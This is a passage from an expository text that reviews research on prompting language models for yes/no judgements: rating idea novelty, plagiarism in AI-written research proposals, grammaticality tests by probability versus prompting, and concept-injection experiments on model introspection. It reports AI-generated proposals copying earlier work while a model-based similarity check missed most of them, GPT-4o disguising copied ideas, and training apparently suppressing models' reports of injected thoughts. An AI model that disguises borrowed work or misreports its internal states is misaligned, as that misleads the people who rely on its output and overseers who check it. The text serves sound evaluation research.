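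### Is a research idea new?

An idea is new only if no earlier paper contains it, so judging novelty takes more than one comparison, whereas a single matching paper is enough to establish sameness. An idea can also combine parts of several papers without being very similar to any of them.

Schopf and Färber built the test in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to a machine learning conference and the reviewers' ratings. A model receives an idea and summaries of related papers, and rates the idea from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Of the 277 ideas in the test set, 15 had a rating of 1. None of the seven models, including GPT-5 and o3, gave any of these a 1. They mostly chose 3 or 4, although their written justifications contained most of the reviewers' arguments.

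Measured by average error, all seven models' ratings were less accurate than those of a program that always answered 3 would have been. The models were off by between 0.93 and 1.04 points on average, which Schopf and Färber describe as relatively low, while the program would have been off by 0.86.

The models may have avoided "not novel" partly because of how the rubric defines it. A 1 is only for ideas whose every aspect already exists in earlier work, so a model that finds one small new detail could be following the rubric correctly when it gives a higher rating. Schopf and Färber, however, assigned the ratings by averaging the reviewers' scores for novelty and significance and sorting the averages into five groups. A reviewer could have given a low score to a paper while still thinking that something in it was new. The definition can't explain why the models also avoided 5.

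In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found the same tendency towards middle ratings in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Only Gemini 3 Pro ever correctly gave a 1 or a 5. Chain-of-thought helped little on open models. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity at the end of their reasoning did better, outperforming the best alternative for each model by an average of 22%. But the classifier learned from 1,104 labelled ideas, far more than any of the prompts contained.

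### Using similarity to find candidates

Some tasks need a degree of similarity rather than a yes-or-no answer. A person who rewrites a text to hide who wrote it may want to know how much its meaning has changed, and a forum can use similarity to show a user the five closest existing questions before they post. Similarity scores can also narrow a search, provided that another step makes the final decision. OpenSanctions, which maintains the database behind Smith and colleagues' study, can't compare every record with every other, so its software first picks out pairs that share parts of names, identifiers or other details. Analysts then decide which pairs describe the same entity.

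The prompt for that decision must allow for none of the candidates being right. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) describes three ways to prompt a model to match records. In the first, the model answers a yes/no question about a single pair. In the second, it decides which of two candidates is more likely to refer to the same thing as a given record, and it has to pick one even if both are wrong. In the third, it selects from a list but can answer 0 if there is no match.

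A search that misses the right candidate can do more harm than a model that judges poorly. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), experts looked for plagiarism in 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. They found that 24% copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the people who wrote that work confirmed it. In the system that produced most of the proposals, a model had already compared each proposal with each of ten retrieved papers and judged whether the two were "substantially similar". This check removed only about 1% of proposals.

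To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers as new proposals. Given both the proposal and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each detected about 89% of the copies. When the models had to find the source through a search engine, Claude detected 51% and GPT-4o 69%. All 480 proposals were copies, so these are true positive rates, and a model that labelled every proposal as plagiarism would have scored 100%. The test also used only one source per proposal, but in nearly half of the real cases that authors confirmed, the method mixed parts of two or three papers, which a check against one paper at a time can easily miss.

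The threshold for finding candidates should therefore be lower than the best threshold for a final verdict. In the example with ten pairs of questions, a threshold of 50 gives the fewest correct verdicts, but it keeps all five matches and removes two of the five other pairs. A second prompt that defines "the same" then has to reject only the remaining three, including the pair about the router. If the owner searched with a threshold of 82, two of the matches would never reach that prompt.

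## Does a wrong answer show that the model lacks the knowledge?

A model that gives a wrong verdict may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to turn it into an answer. For most binary judgements, these cases are hard to tell apart because researchers have no second way to test for that knowledge. Grammar is an exception. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can check whether grammatical sentences get higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, without asking for a verdict.

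*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the two methods with the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method compares the probabilities of the sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 2% and "have" 0.1% after "Every child", and "studied" is equally likely after either. The first sentence is then twenty times as probable as the second, so the model gets this pair right.

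The other method is to ask the model "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and require a yes or no. To answer correctly, the model must also understand the question, apply it to the quoted sentence and give the result in one word. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know the structure of English and still be unable to say whether a sentence was grammatical.

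Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models that are now old. Three were Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The grammar tests used 735 pairs of sentences. In one format, the models answered yes or no about each sentence separately, and in the other they saw both sentences and chose the better one. In other tests, the models predicted the last word of 606 short texts and chose the more plausible ending for 395 sentences, for example whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. Each task had three differently worded prompts.

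The direct method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences, nearly always did best. One exception was a small test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 picked the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time when asked but only 60% of the time by probability. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

Their scoring made the yes/no question harder than the direct method, because a model that answered yes to both sentences scored 50% even if it gave "yes" a higher probability for the grammatical one. Response bias could therefore explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the models also usually scored lower than they did with the direct method when they saw both sentences and had to choose one, with results averaged over both orders.

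### The exchange in PNAS

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) intensified the dispute with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, published in the journal PNAS. They asked three OpenAI models (davinci-002, davinci-003 and the ChatGPT of early 2023) whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were correct, and each model judged each sentence ten times.

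The models were right 57% of the time and answered yes 75% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their replies to the same sentence also varied, with an average of 1.84 out of ten differing from the model's more common answer. Eighty native speakers of English judged the same sentences more consistently and were much better at recognising the ungrammatical ones.

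The lean towards yes was not the main reason for the low accuracy. The published figures imply that davinci-003 answered yes to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. If its evidence were normally distributed, the best possible threshold for answering yes would have raised its accuracy from 56% to only about 63%. The other two models would have stayed just below 60%.

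Dentella and colleagues argue that a speaker who has learned a rule can follow it and notice when somebody breaks it. Anyone who has learned to say "I ate an apple" will reliably reject "I eated an apple". They also anticipate the reply that the models did not understand the question. If critics must accept that excuse, they say, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language, because its defenders can dismiss any test the models fail as unsuitable.

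Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) responded in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* by writing a partner for each sentence that differed only in the relevant point of grammar. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("the trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won"). People had also scored below chance on those sentences, at 47%. Across all the pairs, people were more likely to accept a sentence if the model gave it a higher probability than its partner, with correlations of about 0.7.

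They also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human judges accepted that kind of sentence, which suggests that English speakers disagree about whether it is grammatical.

Finally, they gave the models the same instructions as the human participants, which asked for a C if the sentence was correct and an N if it was not. The bias towards yes disappeared for every model except davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored near chance, which fits the estimate that bias was not their main problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants, even when scored with the disputed labels.

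In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), the original researchers, Leivada, Günther and Dentella, object mainly that the new test replaced an absolute judgement with a relative one. People can say whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a corrected version beside it. If probability reflects grammar, they argue, a probability threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, almost exactly what these models had scored when asked whether the sentences were grammatical.

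They also object that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test were their own, and that the scoring was too generous. One model wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues accepted this as the answer C. This could weaken the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but the reply gives no count of similar answers.

### Can probability judge a sentence on its own?

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues later argued that no such threshold should exist even for a model that knows the grammar perfectly. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical. In simplified form:

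> log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)
> log P(ungrammatical partner) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error) + a constant

Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error. Between unrelated sentences, the messages don't cancel. Suppose that an error makes any sentence a thousand times less probable, and that one message is common and another rare:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
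|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability in both pairs. But no probability threshold classifies all four sentences correctly, because the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is more probable than the grammatical one with the rare message. For example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", which has the rarer message because people seldom write about several moons.

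When the researchers pooled sentences from five English datasets, the AUROC was at most 0.75 for GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency. When they compared each grammatical sentence with its ungrammatical partner, the models were right about 80% of the time. The two figures are roughly comparable because AUROC is the share of randomly matched pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. The difference between them is smaller than the example might suggest, probably in part because the corrections had already removed some of the message's influence from the first figure.

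This answers the claim that overlapping probabilities prove that the model lacks the knowledge. But even on this account, the probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical. The critics developed that point in Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They reasoned that if probability tracked the limits of grammar, ungrammatical sentences should be more surprising than sentences with other kinds of violation. They concluded from their tests that probability is not a reliable proxy for grammaticality.

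Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, judged sentences from the internal representations of 25 models, without asking questions or using sentence probabilities. For each model, they averaged the representations of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical sentences, then drew a line from one average to the other. They classified a new sentence by its position along that line, without comparing it with a paired sentence. This separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models. It also worked for types of error that were not used to draw the line and, to some degree, for other languages. The result weakens the argument that models can only make relative judgements. But finding the line usually took 1,600 labelled sentences, and the method shows that a model contains the information, not that it uses the information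 when asked a question.

### Task demands

Children may also know something but fail a test of it because the question confuses them or they have to remember too much at once. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards a named object well before they can say its name.

Hu and Frank (2024) predicted in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that such demands would hurt weaker models most. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none tuned to follow instructions. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they compared the model's probabilities with its answers to an explicit question. For two kinds of reasoning puzzle, they compared the model's preference among given answers with the answers it wrote.

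The gap between the easier and the harder format tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046). The Pythia and OLMo model families were exceptions on grammar, because all their models stayed close to chance when asked for a judgement, whatever their size. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo-7B on number puzzles and word prediction at ten points during its training, and found that it showed each ability earlier with the easier format.

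A short calculation shows how task demands can pass for a difference in knowledge. Suppose that a small and a large model both prefer the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs. When asked which sentence is better, the large model manages to apply its preference to 95% of the pairs and the small one to only 20%, and both guess on the rest:

> Large model: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%
> Small model: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58%

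An evaluator who saw only these scores would conclude that the large model knows far more grammar. If further training taught the small model to apply its preference to most pairs, its score would rise by up to 30 points, and it could look as if the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

If task demands explain a model's wrong answers, the model should do better on a less demanding test of the same knowledge, such as a comparison of the probabilities it assigns to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If it also assigns higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences, task demands are no longer a good explanation. The explanation can therefore be tested, although Dentella and colleagues complain that it can excuse any failure.

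### Does the gap persist in newer models?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, both by comparing the probabilities they gave to sentences and by asking them directly. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when tested by probability, and larger ones did better when asked. However, the two methods often gave different choices of sentence, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, so a model can appear to have different gaps in its knowledge depending on the method.

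Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that probabilities can do far worse than prompts on a task about emphasis. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on 282 such pairs, with eight ways of marking emphasis, such as capitals and italics.

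All the models scored above chance when judged by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, and the small ones scored lower when asked. But the three larger Gemma 4 models scored much higher than they did by probability when they were shown both sentences and had to choose, with at least one of two prompts. Asking for a yes or no about each sentence generally worked less well than showing both. A constant lean towards yes can't explain this difference, because an item counted as correct whenever the log-odds of "yes" were higher for the better sentence.

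Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without a reason, so the probabilities of emphasised text are low and unreliable. A model that only has to read the emphasis does not have this problem. To test the idea, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with the probability test, and the forced choice did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. A probability test can therefore have task demands of its own.

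*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) used both methods on 19 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each of its 1,444 pairs contains one sentence that follows the rules of standard Ukrainian and one that does not. The prompt labelled the sentences A and B and asked which was correct, and every pair appeared in both orders. Ten of the models nearly always gave the same letter when the order was switched, and so chose the same sentence both times for fewer than 5% of the pairs.

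The researchers conclude that the prompted scores of such models largely measure a preference for one position. This is true of the letters themselves but not of the scores they report, because they averaged the log-odds over the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter. Two models without instruction tuning show the difference. The accuracy of their letters follows from the published figures on consistency:

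| | Letter given in a single order | Log-odds averaged over both orders | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Lapa-12B (Gemma-3-12B with further training on Ukrainian) | 50% | 76% | 89% |

Lapa-12B gave the same letter for both orders of every sentence pair, so half of its answers were bound to be right. But its preference for that letter was usually weaker when the other letter marked the correct sentence. The model therefore had information about the right answer that did not appear in its one-letter replies.

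Only four models chose the same sentence in both orders for more than 60% of the pairs, and all four were instruction-tuned. For three of them, the two methods did not differ significantly. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which scored 77% by probability and 73% when asked. No model without instruction tuning reached 20% consistency, including two with 12 billion parameters, so size alone does not make a model consistent. Instruction tuning did not improve the models' grammatical knowledge, however. In five of six comparisons between versions of the same model, accuracy by probability was lower after tuning.

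The old gap therefore persists mainly in small models and those without instruction tuning. When a current model fails a simple question about grammar, the failure is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than it was for GPT-3. However, these studies tested only open models, not the strongest commercial ones.

### What probabilities cannot settle

Researchers can compare sentence probabilities only if they have access to them. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. With a closed model, an evaluator may have only the wrong answer as evidence.

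Even with access, the result depends on how the evaluator adjusts for length, and no single choice gives the best estimate for every kind of error. Each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. A common correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, and Babarytskyi and colleagues report results with and without it. One test covers the vocative, the form of a name that Ukrainian uses to address somebody. Standard Ukrainian requires "Олеже" (Olezhe) when calling a man named Oleh, but most of the models gave a higher probability to the ordinary form "Олег" (Oleh), which usually has fewer tokens. Average accuracy on these pairs was 15% without the correction and 32% with it. For Lapa-12B, it rose from 56% to 95%. But the correction lowered average accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 95% to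 89%, and on phrases copied from Russian from 77% to 65%.

Probabilities also reflect what a model would write, which may differ from what it can recognise as correct, much as a person may know that "whom" is correct and still write "who". The instruction-tuned version of Lapa preferred the right vocative by uncorrected probability in only 58% of the 300 pairs. When asked, and with both orders averaged, it made about 20 errors on all 1,444 pairs. Even if all of those errors were on vocatives, it chose the right vocative at least 93% of the time. It could therefore identify the correct form even though its probabilities often favoured the wrong one.

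Conversely, a probability test can credit a model with knowledge that it can't use. Hu and Levy compare probabilities to competence, a linguist's term for what a speaker knows, and answers to performance, what the speaker manages to do on a particular occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, rejects that distinction for language models. Katzir argues that a tired person may recover from a mistake with more time, but a model runs the same computation on every occasion, so its failures show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or leaves room for reasoning.

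Most binary judgements have no equivalent of the grammar test. The probability of a comment, for example, shows how likely somebody is to write it, not whether it is toxic. The nearest substitute is the probability of "yes", which can also reveal more than the verdict. MedGemma-27B missed every normal X-ray, but its probability of "yes" ranked the images well. Lapa-12B always gives the same letter, so its answers alone are useless. Its user can average the log-odds over both orders or choose an instruction-tuned version, but neither would help if the model could not tell the sentences apart.

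## Can the wording of a question make a model seem able to introspect?

Researchers can at least compare a model's answers about grammar with the probabilities it gives to sentences, but when they ask whether it is thinking about something, they normally have nothing to compare the answer with. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can write convincing descriptions of thoughts whether or not those descriptions match anything inside them.

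Researchers get round this by changing the model's internal activity themselves, so that they know the right answer. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. To find a pattern that stands for dust, they record the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. They then add the pattern while the model works on a different text:

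> new activations = old activations + strength × pattern for "dust"

This technique is called concept injection. A model that can introspect, in the limited sense these studies test, should report an injection when there is one and not otherwise.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect injected "thoughts". He told each model that a researcher could inject them, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

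The wording of the question mattered even in this experiment. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes 20% of the time without an injected concept and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of 50 replies with an injected concept gave any sign that the model had recognised it.

### One model, 24 prompts

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured how much detection depends on the prompt. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming, and nine concepts, from cats to truth. They injected a concept only while the model processed a prewritten first exchange, and switched the injection off before asking about it. A model stores and reuses the results of its computations on earlier text, so traces of the concept remained even though the visible text was the same with and without an injection. The researchers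 also began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured p(yes) for the next word.

They described the experiment to the model in four ways. The table shows three of them, with balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

| What the prompt says the researcher does | Question | No background text | Best background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injects concepts into the model's activity (true) | "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" | 50% | 70% |
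| Fine-tunes the model towards a concept (false) | "Do you detect finetuning to favour some concept in your previous message?" | about 52% | 84% |
| Makes a concept more salient, by an unstated method | "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" | 68% | 84% |

The fourth description was poetic and asked whether anything was "echoing". Each description appeared either with no background text or with one of five texts of similar length. One text explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The others were meaningless filler ("Lorem ipsum"), a poetic essay on attention, a cheerful piece about growing vegetables, and a history of introspection in human psychology.

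With the true description and no explanatory text, injecting a concept raised the average p(yes) from 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone reading only the model's replies would have concluded that it hadn't detected the injection. With the explanatory text, injection raised p(yes) from 0.8% to 39.9%. Both starting points are close to zero, so they don't explain the difference. Based on these averages, the injection added about 0.4 to the log-odds of "yes" without the text and 4.4 with it.

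The explanatory text also worked best under the false description, where it did even better. The model therefore didn't need a correct account of what the researchers had done. Under the vague description, every text helped and the filler helped most, though filler can't teach a model anything about introspection. This may be because the injection covered the whole first message, so a longer message left more traces of the concept. But the filler made little difference under the true and false descriptions, so length can't be the whole explanation.

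Some prompts made detection worse. With the true description and the poetic essay, p(yes) was 47% without an injection and lower with one. Balanced accuracy under the true description fell as low as 42%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that chatbots learn during training to deny having internal states, and that mentioning injected thoughts triggers this denial while a vague question avoids it. But the vague question may just be easier to answer correctly. A model whose activity still contains traces of "death" could correctly say that some concept is salient without detecting any interference. As with definitions of toxicity, rewording the prompt may have changed what the model had to judge.

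The best prompt for one model can be among the worst for another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the tests on two larger models. With the true description, the explanatory text raised Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy from 55% with no background text to 88.6%. But the other texts also raised it to between 79% and 94%, so the explanation itself may have contributed little. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same text lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The model now reported an injection in 97% of cases without one but, as can be calculated from these figures, in only about 73% of cases with one, so injecting a concept made it less likely to report an injection. A stronger lean towards yes can't explain this, because it would only have pulled balanced accuracy down towards 50%.

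### Ruling out a lean towards yes

An injection might raise p(yes) for any question, which would be a response bias rather than a sign of sensitivity. To test for this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the same concepts and asked control questions unrelated to introspection. For questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, p(yes) moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.

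That control is weaker than it looks, because a probability close to zero hardly moves even when the log-odds change a lot. If p(yes) started at 1 in 60,000, adding 4.4 to the log-odds would raise it only to about 0.14%. On the question about injected thoughts, the same addition takes p(yes) from 0.8% to about 40%. Questions the model found harder are a better comparison. On debatable ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, p(yes) moved by up to 8 points. On questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the prompts it moved more than on the injection question. Some of the apparent detection could therefore be a general effect on uncertain answers.

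In one of two stronger controls, the researchers replaced the concept with random noise of the same size. The noise raised p(yes) by an average of 0.24 points across 16 of the prompts, while real concepts raised it by 21.1 points. So disturbing the model isn't enough by itself to produce the larger increase, although concepts might still push the model towards "yes" in a way that noise does not.

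In the other control, the model saw a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order, and had to give the number of the injected one instead of answering yes or no. A tendency to say yes, or to say words related to the concept, would not help it choose the right number. With the most favourable prompt, a reading taken shortly before the model's output gave "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the right answer, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%. It never correctly identified cats or bread. Some of the high scores reflect the model's tendency to favour certain answers whichever concept was injected. With the true description and the explanatory text, "programming" received 43% of the probability across all the injected concepts.

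The prompt that combined the poetic description with the history of human introspection gave the best results for naming concepts, but yes/no detection with it was at chance. An evaluator who asked only the yes/no question with that prompt would have found no evidence that the model had information about the concepts.

### A yes that disappears before the output

The model's final step turns the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next word. Researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see roughly what the model would have answered at that point. In Qwen-32B, which has 64 layers, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that with an injection, p(yes) approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and then fell sharply in the last two or three. The pattern was similar across prompts, including those for which the model's final answer was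 a nearly certain "no".

A model can therefore output "no" despite a strong signal a few layers earlier. Without a control question, though, a "yes" from layer 60 could reflect a general lean toward "yes", just as one from layer 64 could. The naming test again gives better evidence, because information about which concept the researchers had injected also peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then dropped.

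Lederman and Mahowald (2026) object in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that such readings show only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In experiments on large open models, Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably identify it, and that the models then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

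*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers evidence that training suppresses these reports. Removing Gemma 3 27B's pattern of activity associated with refusing requests increased its reports of an injection from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials with one, and from 0% to 7.3% of trials without one. False alarms rose far less than correct reports, which suggests that the increase didn't come only from a lower threshold for reporting an injection. Before its chatbot training, the same model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so counting only correct reports would rate it far above the finished chatbot, which scored 10.8%.

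### The same push on every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026, first published December 2025) found a case in *Detecting the Disturbance* where the lean explains all of the apparent introspection. They injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a sentence, then asked it to answer YES or NO to whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, the log-odds of YES were −3.96, and the researchers counted anything higher as a detection. By this measure, the strongest injections at the earliest layer gave 97.3% accuracy.

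The strongest injections raised the log-odds of YES by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The model appeared to detect the injections because they pushed it towards YES regardless of the question.

The decisive control compares changes in log-odds rather than the model's answers, which can mislead. A forum post, *Introspection or confusion?*, suggests that any strong disturbance tends to move the log-odds towards zero, which shifts a firm "no" towards "yes". Suppose the log-odds of "yes" start at −3 for the question about injected thoughts and at −8 for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" If an injection raises both by 4, they become 1 and −4. The model then answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second,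 so it seems to pass the control, although the injection affected both questions equally. The post reports this pattern in Mistral 22B at intermediate injection strengths.

Lindsey's control found no increase in how often Claude said yes to unrelated questions. It tested only those questions, so it could miss a push towards yes that doesn't affect them. But Claude also had to name the right concept, and a general lean towards yes wouldn't enable it to do that.

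The same data can also lead researchers to misread a control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the two kinds of question in Llama-3.1-8B and treats it as evidence that the model's yeses reflect real sensitivity to the injection. But if the answers to both kinds move together, a general push toward yes is the simpler explanation.

Hahami and colleagues next asked questions that could not be answered "yes". In one test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They repeated every pair with the strengths swapped to cancel any position bias. Llama chose correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama identified the sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Both abilities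 appeared only when they injected the concept in the first few layers.

With the yes/no question, the model seemed to detect the injection, but there was only a push towards YES. Once the researchers subtracted that push, the model seemed to have no information about the injection. Asking for the location showed that it did have usable information. But these prompts state that there is an injection, and in the test with ten sentences the researchers also wrote the beginning of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought." The results can't show that the model would report an injection without being told to expect one.

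### Adding a third answer

Even an honest "yes" to a question about injection may mean only that something seems odd. In the usual experiment, researchers either inject a concept or do nothing, so "something is odd" and "somebody altered my activations" are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) added trials that left the activations alone but opened the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

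At first, the models could still choose only between an injection and nothing. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the trials with a manipulated prompt but no injection. The first two results alone would look like a modest ability to introspect. All three together fit a sensitivity to anything unusual better than a general lean towards yes, since the model never said yes in the ordinary trials.

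Singh and colleagues then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one of their two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When there was a real injection, the model was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt. With only two options, many of those answers might have counted as successful introspection. The manipulated prompt is the important control here because it separates detecting an injection from detecting an oddity. The third answer option lets the model indicate the difference if it can.

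Singh and colleagues conclude that the models fail to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts, though their figures leave room for a slight ability to do so. When Llama reported either kind of interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. But the results varied widely between concepts, and the model was near chance with the other wording.

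Some of Llama's errors in the three-way test may also come from the demands of the task rather than a failure of introspection. A manipulated prompt contains a plain statement that the model is obsessed with something, such as sushi. Llama only had to read the prompt to answer correctly, but in 55% of these trials it said that nothing had happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a strange prompt also changes a model's internal states, so a model might detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source.

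Even reliable reports of altered activations would not have settled whether the model can introspect. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be reliable, but few people would call that introspection.

### One model that misses and invents injections

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from a study of models that accept images. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey picture, injected one of 150 concepts, and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. In 34.7% of trials, the model reported the injection and named the concept without claiming to see it. It reported an injection in only three of the 972 trials without one.

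The injection was active while the model answered, so it could have put the word into the reply directly. To check, the researchers kept the injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind. The model then gave the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. This test is a control for the model's naming of the concept, just as control questions are for its yes answers. None of the four other models that could take the same test passed it. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of injections but named 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it gave as first words.

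Gemma's success depended on small details of the prompt. The standard version said that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the success rate fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, mostly because the model more often claimed to see the concept in the grey picture. When the researchers kept the sentence but asked about the injection before asking what the model saw, the rate fell to zero. With a differently worded introduction, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. For example, it reported "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

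Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then looked for a pattern of activity that distinguished trials in which the model leaned towards reporting an injection from those in which it leaned against. Adding this pattern under the prompt that had produced no reports raised the success rate from zero to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The model had already been able to name the concepts, but the order of the questions had kept them out of its answer. When the researchers added the same pattern under the standard prompt, however, the false alarm rate reached 83%.

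One answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has an ability. A "no" is especially weak evidence if training may have taught the model to deny having the ability, and a "yes" can come from a general tendency to say "yes", sensitivity to anything unusual, or wording that invites the claim. Giving the model the same prompt with and without an injected concept can show that its answer depends on the injection. To find out why, researchers have to ask other questions, such as which concept they injected, where they put it, or whether the prompt could have caused the answer.

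## How should models be compared when the prompt moves the verdict?

When one model outperforms another on a particular set of prompts, different prompts might have put the other model ahead. Verdicts can also change even if the prompt stays the same, because most services choose each word partly at random. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this random variation, but it doesn't help if the wording suits one model better than the other. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect of wording separately from random variation.

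### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Suppose a judge says yes to an item with probability q₁ under one prompt and q₂ under another. Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2q₁(1 − q₁), because one run has to say yes and the other no. If the evaluator runs each prompt once, the chance that the verdicts differ is

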